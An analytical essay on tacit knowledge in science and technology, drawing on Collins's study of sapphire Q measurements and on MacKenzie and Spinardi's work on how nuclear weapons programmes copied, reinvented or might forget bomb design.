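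- Concealed knowledge is what people keep to themselves on purpose, or what a journal has no room to print.
- Mismatched salience, as with the brakes on the borrowed bicycle, arises in a laboratory when two groups attend to different variables. Collins puts the length of the thread and the degree of vacuum under this heading, or under concealment, or both.
- Ostensive knowledge is what a person can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel, but not through words, diagrams or photographs. His example is how much care to take over the clamp.
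- Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that matters although its owner doesn't realize it. A visitor may pick it up without either of them noticing. The choice of thread belongs partly here.
- Uncognized knowledge is what people use without knowing how they do it, as when they form acceptable sentences in their native language. If it can never be explained, it is also "uncognizable". Collins thinks that none of it passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science.

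These categories overlap. Grease, for example, falls under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. Some of these items were also in print. The Moscow book mentions that a fatty film at the point of contact is important, and gives pork fat as an example. It also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, though Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The builders who put their capacitor on the bench had the same trouble with a circuit diagram.

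Collins argues that there is no exact language for how much care a clamp needs. That is true, but the Glasgow group would have learned a good deal from a sentence advising readers to keep adjusting the clamp for days, even when the readings agree.

Knowing how much grease to use is the best candidate for knowledge that nobody could write down. A Glasgow physicist, "Ericson", told Collins that he could tell whether there was enough by looking at the greasy band. In the run that Collins watched, Ericson thought there was slightly too little. But he said this to explain a Q that had already come out lower than he expected. Predicting the Q from the look of the band before the run would have been better evidence of a trained eye.

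### Trust, and how hard to try

When a group fails to repeat a result, its decision whether to continue depends on whether its members believe the result. Western physicists had reasons both to believe the Moscow values and to doubt them. The values broke no law of physics, and errors in this experiment tend to make a reading too low. But one scientist described the Russian technique to Collins as "black magic", and after the Cold War few people in the West knew how to rank a Russian laboratory. The Caltech theorist Kip Thorne strongly supported Braginsky, but Braginsky had also publicly disagreed with the American experimenter Robert Dicke over an earlier result.

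A few days in Moscow convinced the Glasgow group to trust the Russians' claims, although they saw no high Q there. Donald explained that after working with someone for a week "you either trust them or you don't". The group stayed confident through the winter of failures and even after the news about the crystal. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence almost as disproof.

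That was partly a judgement of character, but Donald also described watching Checkhov at the apparatus. Checkhov would suggest a small change and the reading would improve, or he would warn that a change would make it worse, and it did. Successful predictions like these are ordinary evidence of competence. They justified the group's confidence in his technique more than in any particular number, and he was wrong about the crystal.

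Collins concludes that trust leads to replication at least as much as replication leads to trust. Another physicist told him that his own laboratory regularly tried to build helium–neon lasers, which took so much patience to line up that anyone who did not already know they could work would never believe it.

Collins therefore proposes that papers should report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and a new sample now takes about 7 two-hour runs, with a range of 1 to 13. He calls such figures a "second order measure of skill" because they describe how difficult the skill is, not how to perform it. Readers could also learn from them whether the task stays difficult after the first success, as golf does, unlike cycling.

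He admits that under present conventions, authors would feel they were confessing weakness. The proposal is still good, and it also weakens the case for personal contact. If patience was the most important thing Glasgow learned, the group could have learned much of it from a line of figures in the Moscow book, though not which things to vary.

### Results obtained without a visit

Collins reports two pieces of evidence that other laboratories did not need Moscow's help. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire. An American group also seemed to have measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method. Collins accepts both and says that people can repeat a difficult measurement by reinventing the old method or inventing a new one.

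The Australian claim is the more damaging of the two because it concerns the same material and much the same method. If it was correct, physicists who had not learned from Checkhov reached the goal at almost the same time as those who had. But we can't tell from a brief mention how long they had worked or what informal advice they had received. The result in glass shows only that a laboratory can measure very small losses without learning the Moscow technique.

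A fuller account comes from the University of Western Australia, though possibly not from the experiment Collins had in mind. In *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, Locke, Tobar and Ivanov reported a Q of at most 6 × 10⁷ with tungsten wire, but more than 10⁸ with niobium. Braginsky's published work gave them a formula for the energy lost through the wire and told them that the crystal's surface was important where the wire touched it. They then measured how much the wire's length and a thin layer of grease affected their own crystal, which vibrated 53,000 times a second.

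| Length of wire (mm) | Q without grease | Q with grease |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁷ |
| 36.5 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁷ |
| 37.5 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 38.0 | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁷ |

Without grease, one extra millimetre of wire raised the Q fivefold, and another half millimetre took away most of the gain. Grease raised the Q at every length, but least at the best one. An outsider can use this table, at least with a similar crystal and wire. It gives figures for two things the Glasgow group had learned by watching, so the user has to judge only the thickness of the grease.

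### How a craft becomes routine

Collins lists four routes by which a procedure that once depended on tacit knowledge becomes ordinary. First, people meet, and what was not obvious to the newcomers becomes obvious. This deals with concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge. Second, science advances, so that people recognize what mattered in their habits and can explain it to somebody they have never met. Third, knowledge can spread while remaining tacit, as more people pick it up from one another. Fourth, somebody may black-box the skill in a "turnkey" device.

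Sapphire made some progress along the first three. Caltech was among the places that had failed before 1999, but its physicists Willems and Busby (2003), in *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, reported Qs of at least 2 × 10⁸ in two 40-kilogram sapphires made as prototypes for detector mirrors. They mention in passing that they polished the wires and greased them with lard, but not how much lard they used. Understanding was still incomplete, because they could not explain why a spare fused silica mirror they also measured had a much higher Q than others of its kind.

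The cyclotron first spread through people trained at Berkeley, but equipment has since made much of their skill unnecessary for users. Dennis notes that a manufacturer can now buy a synchrotron, a later type of particle accelerator, to make computer chips with X-rays. PCR no longer requires "golden hands" either, and its users don't need to have studied with its inventor, Kary Mullis. In both cases, black-boxing has replaced the original skill with that of running the machine, which is much easier to teach. The people who design and repair the machines still need to know much more.

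Somebody has to want the device enough to pay for its development, and demand for sapphire measurements was never likely to match demand for copies of DNA. That demand probably weakened further when the Moscow group found that sapphire had a drawback as a mirror material. It expands with heat much more than fused silica does, and Mitrofanov and colleagues explain that the resulting losses keep it out of detectors that work at room temperature. The Japanese detector KAGRA, which cools its mirrors, uses sapphire. In 2015 Bourhill and colleagues were still hanging their crystal from a loop of wire, and had to make a new suspension for every length they tried.

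## Copying the atomic bomb

Laboratories that failed to copy the TEA laser or the sapphire measurement could give up without losing much, and some did. The governments that set out to build an atomic bomb after 1945 spent heavily and kept going, and some had a detailed description of a working bomb. A failed bomb is also hard to mistake for a successful one. The spread of the bomb is therefore a good test of how much documents can help someone determined to copy a device. MacKenzie and Spinardi used it as such a test, and MacKenzie included a version of their study in his essay collection *Knowing Machines*.

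A bomb programme has to obtain fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and then make it into a weapon. Producing the material requires reactors or enrichment plants and uses most of the money. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for tacit knowledge mainly in designing and making the weapon. But almost every country that has tested a bomb had to work on both the material and the weapon at once, so the date of its first test doesn't show which one caused the delay.

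### What the physicists expected

The American physicists thought designing the weapon would be the easy part. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory was first planned for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

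Some of this growth was unrelated to tacit knowledge. The laboratory took on the purification of plutonium, which was not in the original plan. In 1944 its physicists also had to abandon one of their designs after discovering that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied before. Anyone who knew about this difference could write it down. Most of the remaining work was engineering that the physicists had not foreseen.

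MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists might have lacked only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. They think the historical evidence suggests otherwise, but add that historians have not studied it with this question in mind.

The later programmes are a better test because by then a working bomb existed and people had written about it. If the written part was enough, a country with the material and a good description should have had little trouble. If tacit knowledge mattered, MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned, making the bomb again would be about as hard as making it the first time, and even a deliberate copy might come out different. These are their approximate dates for the first five countries:

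| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Extensive contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Every later country took longer than the first to build an atomic bomb, which seems to confirm that copying was hard. The individual histories support this less strongly, because each country also lacked something besides know-how.

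### The Soviet Union

Soviet spies supplied their country's atomic bomb project with thousands of pages of documents. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, was reviewing a new batch of about 3,000 pages. A physicist who joined the intelligence service after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, most of them American reports. Both figures appear in *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb.

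The most useful documents came from Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos with the British team. His diagram and description of the bomb reached Yuli Khariton, the leader of the Soviet design group, in the second half of 1945. Khariton's group had already started its own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. Nobody in the group had worked on the American project.

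When Khariton asked for 70 people for his new laboratory, someone asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. The scientists were also amateurs at production, so in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. The bomb they tested in 1949 was "very close" to the American original, with "minor differences".

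Dennis concludes that the Soviet team had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge, but the evidence doesn't quite show this. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no industry for making plutonium and had to create one. Khariton's group, however skilled, could not test a bomb without plutonium, and producing it could account for most of the four years before the first test.

The repeated calculations are also ambiguous evidence. The team couldn't ask the scientists who wrote the stolen papers about a doubtful figure, and a mistake would have wasted plutonium that had taken years to make, so the team had good reason to check everything even if it understood everything. The need for a production engineer is better evidence that the papers left out practical skill, but the Soviet Union already had this skill elsewhere.

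The documents did save the Soviet project the effort of trying every route to a bomb that the Americans had tried. The Americans had pursued several in parallel because they did not know which would work. Fuchs's material and the Smyth Report, an official history that the American government published in 1945, gave the Soviet leaders the confidence to drop some of these routes and concentrate on plutonium first.

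### Britain

Britain's project, unlike the Soviet one, had people who had worked at Los Alamos. More than twenty members of the British wartime mission had been there, some in central roles. An American law of 1946 ended the collaboration. The British had agreed to leave the written records behind, so the returning scientists compiled a manual from memory, hoping that it would spare the country "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, who also helped the Soviet Union copy the same bomb, remembered more than anyone else, no doubt because of his spying, and had taken papers with him.

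The manual saved the British team little work. The former Los Alamos scientists could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but they had not worked on every part. In several areas they knew what the finished article was like but not how it was made. A 1944 plan had assumed that fewer than 400 people could staff a British atomic research establishment, including its weapons work. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

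Much of what the British lacked was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people at Los Alamos could have shared if the law had allowed it. Britain also had less money than the Americans to spend on fissile material, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. These shortages probably explain why Britain took five years with veterans of Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union, where Stalin gave the programme enormous priority, took four without any. The comparison suggests that personal contact was not the main thing a copyist needed.

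The British also failed to produce an exact copy, though they wanted the security of a design that had already worked. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish the assembly in flight. Assembly in flight worried them for other reasons, and in 1950 William Penney, the project's leader, decided to change the design.

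*First Waltz*, a history of Blue Danube, the first British atomic bomb to enter service, gives three reasons why the bomb became a local design: incomplete knowledge, the needs of British production, and technologists' desire to modify things. Only the first reason supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that copies will differ because their builders lack tacit knowledge. Some of the changes were improvements, such as safer loading.

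The same history describes how much work remained after the first successful test in October 1952. The first bombs reached the Royal Air Force in November 1953 as hand-crafted prototypes, three years before an aircraft dropped a live one. The leading team seems to have included few conventional engineers, and one assessment called the design "sound enough in principle, but unpolished in the engineering sense". Firms and government laboratories modified the bomb for years before the air force could easily store, maintain and rely on it.

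### Livermore

The American government opened a second weapons laboratory, founded by Teller, at Livermore, California, in September 1952. This should have been the clearest test of all. Livermore could draw on the national stock of fissile material, so it did not have to produce any. Staff with the right clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had written. But they had little experience. The core of the laboratory was about forty people from Berkeley, including about twenty physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and relations with Los Alamos were too tense for easy collaboration in person.

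Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed up. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb, tested in April 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

Dennis presents this as an excellent example of how hard it is to build a bomb from documents without the necessary skill. But Livermore was not trying to build what the documents described. Its leaders had chosen not to repeat what Los Alamos had done, and its first two devices used an unfamiliar material in the hope of making smaller weapons. A new design can fail for reasons that nobody yet knows. Inexperience may still have played a part, since more experienced designers might have foreseen the trouble or refused to try the design. It is impossible to say how large a part, because the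 laboratory never attempted a plain copy of a Los Alamos design.

Foreign programmes chose more cautiously and did better. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could find out, every country's first test succeeded. They admit that this seems to count against a strong version of their view.

### France, China and Pakistan

France and China built atomic bombs without copying anything or getting help from experienced designers. French physicists had taken part in the wartime project, but only in producing materials. The French government did not commit to building a weapon until 1954, partly because many people thought only a superpower could build one. Britain's test in 1952 weakened that belief. By 1957 the French project employed more than 750 people, not counting those making plutonium, and it tripled in size over the next two years.

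The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 but did not deliver it. It did supply a reactor, plans for a uranium plant and training for thousands of engineers. The two Soviet weapons designers who went to China said so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". They shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but the Chinese could still read some of them and found the data useful. China's programme took about nine years and involved several hundred thousand people.

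Most of the difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in both countries were practical engineering problems, much like those of the earlier programmes. They call these efforts reinventions. The word fits, but it also makes their theory harder to refute, because they can explain any failure without contact as a lack of tacit knowledge and any success without contact as reinvention. The claim that reinvention is slow and expensive can still be tested, but the dates can't settle it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that money, urgency and the production of fissile material all affect how long a programme takes, so they refuse to estimate how many months or years it takes to design a bomb.

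MacKenzie and Spinardi's own figures also contain an exception, in that three of the four countries that moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb after the United States did so faster than the Americans had. The two researchers suggest that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first bomb than for later ones. By then each country also had experienced staff and working plants, and knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known at first.

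Pakistan is potentially the most informative case. American officials have said that China gave it a detailed bomb design, reportedly for one China had tested in 1966. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite reports that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of the design. One official compared it to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Dennis, who warns that he relies on news reports, adds that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. He concludes that the gift hardly affected how quickly Pakistan progressed.

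This account rests on what officials and newspapers have said about a secret programme. If it is right, Pakistan had a proven design and the material to use it, and was still slow, which would be the best evidence in this history that documents are not enough. But outsiders don't know when the Pakistani engineers first had a device that would have worked, or how long they would have taken without the Chinese design, so they can't tell how much time it saved.

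### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore set out to learn how far a small country could get towards building an atomic bomb without secret information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to see whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a "credible weapon design" from unclassified sources. People then called the risk that an unknown number of further countries would build the bomb the "Nth country problem". The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving reports on the project, which government reviewers have heavily censored.

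Livermore began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open literature and get unclassified help with computing. An informal committee supervised them, but they could communicate with it only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give them a hint. The rule was a sensible precaution against the kind of unspoken help that Collins had in mind.

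The designers could have produced a simpler uranium weapon much sooner. They chose a plutonium one because it had more potential for development and they found the problem more challenging. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, said this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results.

They had a final draft by December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. Nobody told them whether the design was any good until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the reports, told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

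This is strong evidence that the outline of a workable bomb was no longer a secret in the 1960s, and that people could work it out without learning from an experienced designer. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the three knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of further research on explosives and nuclear physics. They were also unusually able. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Few small countries in 1964 could have given them computers and a library like Livermore's.

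A paper design, however, leaves out most of the work. The experimenters assumed that their imaginary country already had enough plutonium and the factories, workshops and test facilities it needed. The report estimated that the plants for making the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. A machine shop could supposedly have made the device from the drawings, but nobody tried, and the builders of the British and Soviet bombs had much of their trouble in the machine shop. *First Waltz* opens with a remark by Peter Jones, a former director of Britain's weapons establishment, that theoretical modelling is an essential start, design takes much more effort, and "making it is the largest task of all".

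Experienced Livermore staff also judged, without a test, that the bomb would work, using knowledge that the three designers didn't have. A country without such people would have been less certain of the design and might have needed to test it. The designers thought their bomb credible without a test. They may have been right, but they had never built anything of the kind, and Livermore's own first designers had presumably been confident too.

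The National Security Archive cites a comment by Frank as support for the importance of tacit knowledge. He said that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer "knowledge and understanding" than to steal blueprints. This is probably true, but it seems at odds with the result of his own experiment, in which the three physicists came to understand the subject without any such transfer.

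### Centrifuges and foreign training

The expense of fissile material has been the chief obstacle in all these cases. If that obstacle is gone, know-how is one of the few left. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that it is gone, and that the need for know-how did little to keep fissile material expensive. He writes about the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium useful in weapons from the rest.

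After studying the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, Kemp concludes that nearly every state could now make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that other countries could refuse to export. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks lack of access to technology held countries back until the 1970s and 1980s, after which the technology stopped advancing while the countries' own abilities grew. MIT News reports that, according to his findings, existing controls would not have stopped the past programmes he studied. He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want weapons, and less to technology.

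Kemp's argument is a real problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had suggested that the need to rebuild tacit knowledge slows a programme down and makes it easier to detect. The small teams Kemp describes may well have had to rebuild some, but doing so evidently took them little effort. Centrifuges only supply the material, though, so we can learn little from his evidence about how hard it is to turn enriched uranium into a weapon.

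Iran's early centrifuges are one example of such rebuilding. Physics Today reports that Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, but many of their machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to a small habit of the technicians who assembled them. Nobody had warned them about it, presumably because people who already knew took it for granted. They lost a number of machines and probably some weeks before finding the cause. This was relational knowledge, since a sentence from an experienced person would have prevented both losses, and a determined state could easily tolerate the delay.

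In the same article, Alisa Carrigan also finds that, contrary to a common view, successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, usually for civil nuclear research, and then brought them home. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services abroad, and paid to keep them at work in Russia, but the feared exodus never happened.

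Her main example is South Africa, where five of the laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Dennis describes a possible exception in Iran, which appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

Foreign training weakens the evidence that countries reinvented the bomb without personal contact. MacKenzie and Spinardi's table records contact with earlier bomb designers, but an engineer who has spent two years at a foreign reactor has also learned by working beside skilled people. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that civil nuclear power and conventional military work can supply relevant tacit knowledge. A country can therefore acquire much of this knowledge legally and in person without meeting anyone who has built a bomb.

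### Management, and how long a delay

The political scientist Jacques Hymans asks why the nuclear programmes that states have started since about 1970 have generally taken longer than the early ones, and why more of them have failed, even though the technology has become easier to obtain. Kemp's argument makes this pattern more puzzling. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists and engineers do such work well if the state lets them organize it by the standards of their profession, but badly if rulers interfere, demand quick results and reward loyalty above competence. He thinks that many of the later programmes had rulers of this kind.

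Iraq, one of Hymans's main cases, began its programme in the mid-1970s with generous funding and high priority. Its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly, and its agents bought much of the equipment from Western companies. The programme had not produced a bomb by 1991, when international inspectors began dismantling it after the Gulf War. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as evidence that a country cannot simply buy a substitute for tacit knowledge, and quote an assessment that Iraq's great weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel".

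Iraq failed partly because it had trouble getting material for a bomb. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, which left Iraq with the harder route of enriching uranium. Dennis points out that the Iraqis then relied on a slow method from the American wartime project. Bad management may have caused much of the rest of the failure, including the lack of skilled people, since a programme that frightens its scientists or promotes the wrong ones will not build up skill. A shortage of know-how is hard to separate from bad management in such a case, because each produces the other.

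A change of leadership with the same staff would be stronger evidence, and the early American programme came close to that. Dennis recounts that little happened under the government's first Uranium Committee, and that real work began only in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush took charge of a new research organization. American physicists had not become more skilled that summer, but the war in Europe had become more urgent, so the change of leadership can't fully explain the progress.

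Hymans's explanation seems to fit the slowest programmes better than missing know-how does. France and China started without experienced bomb designers and finished within a decade, so a lack of such designers alone can hardly explain why Iraq spent about fifteen years without success. Hymans's explanation is weaker on why well-run programmes, such as Britain's, had so much practical trouble with a design that some of their members had helped to create.

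Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a "show stopper", a position between those of people who think it decisive and people who dismiss it. A state with time, money, a civil nuclear programme and a firm intention to build a bomb will be hard to stop, as North Korea demonstrated. But if other governments interrupt its learning, they gain time for diplomacy or economic pressure. Dennis is also sceptical about ready-made weapons factories. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised one to Libya, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it without depending on the supplier for every skill.

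This position fits the record better than either extreme, though it is so cautious that few findings could contradict it. Its practical value depends on how long the delay is, and no case shows its length. Measuring it would require a programme that had the fissile material from the start, tried to make a plain copy from documents, and let outsiders see how long it took. Livermore had the material but would not copy. Pakistan may have had the material and a design, but kept its work secret. For Iran's centrifuges the delay was probably a matter of weeks, but it involved only one fault in one machine.

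## Whether nuclear weapons could be forgotten: designers' judgement and Fogbank

If a country without experienced bomb designers has to rebuild much of their knowledge for itself, a country that has such designers could also lose that knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their 1995 summary for The Independent, Mackenzie and Spinardi call the belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented "largely wrong". People who think nuclear disarmament is pointless often appeal to this belief. A group of prominent American scholars compared the bomb's discovery to that of fire and concluded that "it cannot be undone".

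### The uninvention thesis

Uninvention is the loss of a technology when the people who could make it are gone, so that later builders would have to reinvent it rather than just copy it. The argument that this could happen to nuclear weapons has four steps.

- Designing and making the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
- Explicit knowledge survives in libraries, but tacit knowledge fades unless people practise it and teach it to their successors.
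- If design and production stopped for long enough (two generations, for example), nobody alive would have the tacit part.
- Later builders would still have documents and perhaps some old weapons to examine, but these leave out part of what a builder needs, so the builders would have to work it out again.

MacKenzie draws a parallel with making stone tools, a skill that died out in industrial societies and that some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered. They had old tools to study but no instructions, so they can't be sure that they strike the flint as the original toolmakers did. This example supports the thesis less than it seems to, because the archaeologists recovered the skill or developed one just as good, and a government that wants a bomb won't care whether its engineers work as their predecessors did.

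The claim is also narrower than the word "uninvention" suggests. In the abstract of their 1995 article, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the weapons would be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". They don't expect the physics to disappear, and they accept that much of the once secret explicit knowledge is now permanently public. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt eventually failed, and it drew a great deal of attention to the article. By the late 1980s there was an illustrated coffee-table book on the subject.

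They give three reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty of starting again. Past programmes have shown roughly how hard the task is, people can learn some of the skills in civil nuclear power or conventional weapons work, and there may be simpler ways to build a crude bomb. They say South Africa took such short cuts to some extent. With these qualifications, the thesis is about how long rebuilding would take and how much it would cost. France and China each built a bomb within about a decade without experienced designers, and a state that had disarmed would probably start with better records than they had.

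A delay could still matter a lot. Some supporters of disarmament hope that states without weapons would go on deterring one another through their ability to rebuild them. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the arms-control specialist Christopher Ford's warning that in weapons design "it can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". If he is right, a state that cheats would need longer to get a bomb, which would make disarmament safer. But its neighbours couldn't count on rebuilding their own weapons in time, which might make them less willing to disarm.

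MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that a country might accidentally uninvent its weapons if it kept them but stopped testing them. The United States began to run this risk in September 1992, when Congress halted nuclear testing.

### What the designers knew

Shortly after the tests stopped, the case that nuclear weapons could be forgotten rested largely on what designers had told MacKenzie and Spinardi. The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, including designers and the specialists who supported their computing. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so the sociologists learned how designers worked but not the features of particular weapons.

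Designers relied on large computer programs called codes. A modern one ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. The designers insisted that no code could calculate from basic physics how a weapon would behave. If one could, a newcomer with a copy of it would need little help from anyone. One designer said that they couldn't even write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another thought the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50.

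The codes therefore contained approximations, which designers adjusted until the results agreed with past tests. Even so, they counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood, so designers couldn't tell whether it would be right about a different weapon.

The designers' judgement was a feel for which parts of a code to trust, and for how much age, temperature or a chance flaw in manufacture would affect a weapon. They also used it on small matters. A weapon has thousands of parts, and some get scratched in the factory. Throwing away or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much, so the plants sent reports to the laboratories and asked designers to decide whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a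 month for each weapon system.

One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook and gave up because it was "too dynamic". This is better evidence than a general claim that the work is an art, because someone with the knowledge had seriously tried to write it down. But it was only one attempt, and the designer may have been bad at writing textbooks.

A new designer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy, forty of them at Livermore. On either estimate, a few dozen retirements could remove most of the experience.

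The designers had an interest in saying all this. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, points out that opponents of a test ban had argued since the 1950s that the laboratories needed tests to keep up their expertise. A designer who says that codes cannot replace judgement is also defending the tests that gave designers their judgement and their standing. But designers gain nothing by admitting that some weapons fell short of their predictions and that they still don't know why. Tests had also checked their judgement against results, at least on the larger questions, though they rarely checked a decision about a scratch.

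### After the last test

Nuclear tests had trained the designers as well as checking their designs. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), which is based on fieldwork at Los Alamos, describes a cycle in which staff designed an experimental device, built it and exploded it in Nevada. Late in the Cold War, each cycle took between six months and five years. Several cycles overlapped, so newcomers always had a test to work on with experienced colleagues. New designs also replaced old ones often enough to keep the average age of the weapons below about 15 years.

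When the cycle stopped, the laboratories still had to certify every year that the weapons would work, but they now relied on computer simulations, smaller experiments, inspection of old parts and data from past tests. Designers told McNamara that they had become "assessors" or "analysts". One of them, whom she calls Robert, said that his profession had never needed an equivalent of the bar examination because nuclear tests had shown who was competent. He wanted to know who would certify the experts' replacements.

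Gusterson (2005), another anthropologist of the laboratories, calls this the "virtual" period, which followed a "charismatic" period and then a "routine" one. He says its tasks include using present-day physics to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s, and converting old two-dimensional codes into three-dimensional ones for new kinds of supercomputer. These tasks also require skill, but a different skill from designing a weapon and finding out a few years later whether it works.

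Meanwhile, experienced people were leaving. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* cites an official commission's finding that Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left. The laboratories responded by archiving documents and filming veterans discussing old projects. Designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year course called TITANS, in which newcomers wrote a thesis and defended it before senior designers. Lecturers taught the physics alongside stories of embarrassing failures and of designers who had made an unpromising idea work.

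Practical exercises were harder to arrange. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' engineering, planned a flight test of a bomb guidance system in 1998, partly to keep its engineers in practice. Sandia cancelled the project after critics accused it of evading the limits Congress had set on weapons design.

The paper casts doubt on how much the archives could preserve. A drawing or memo made sense to the people preparing a particular test, but it loses much of its meaning once they have gone. The anthropologist watched one retired man annotate data from a test in the 1980s. He explained that many things could have affected the quality of the data, and that somebody without experience of tests might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. His notes would preserve some of this knowledge, but only for the data he had time to annotate.

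Yet the same paper finds that MacKenzie and Spinardi misjudged what would happen. Nearly fifteen years after the last test, many of the most experienced designers had gone, but the programmes were well funded and recruiting, and nobody had openly challenged the reliability of the weapons. The anthropologist argues that a shared mission held the community together while its methods changed, and that newcomers became members of it as well as learning its techniques.

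This is a good account of how an institution survives, but it doesn't settle whether the knowledge survived. Before 1992, a designer whose judgement had declined would eventually have had a failed test. Afterwards, the main sign of competence was that other experts and the government trusted the laboratory's assessments, and they might do so even if the designers' judgement had declined.

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, objected, on different grounds, that the uninvention thesis puts too much weight on designers. He argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties and changes with the work instead of vanishing. He called attention to "transactional knowledge", which these groups need to work with one another. An engineer, for instance, has to know what to ask a machinist and how to interpret the answer.

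The old nuclear tests support his first point. A complicated test could involve hundreds of people, including physicists, machinists, drillers, geologists and crane operators, and *TRUTH is Generated HERE* concludes that no single person ever understood everything about it. If fifty designers retired, less knowledge would therefore be lost than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, provided the other specialists kept working together. By the same reasoning, a country could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons if it closed the whole weapons complex and its specialists scattered.

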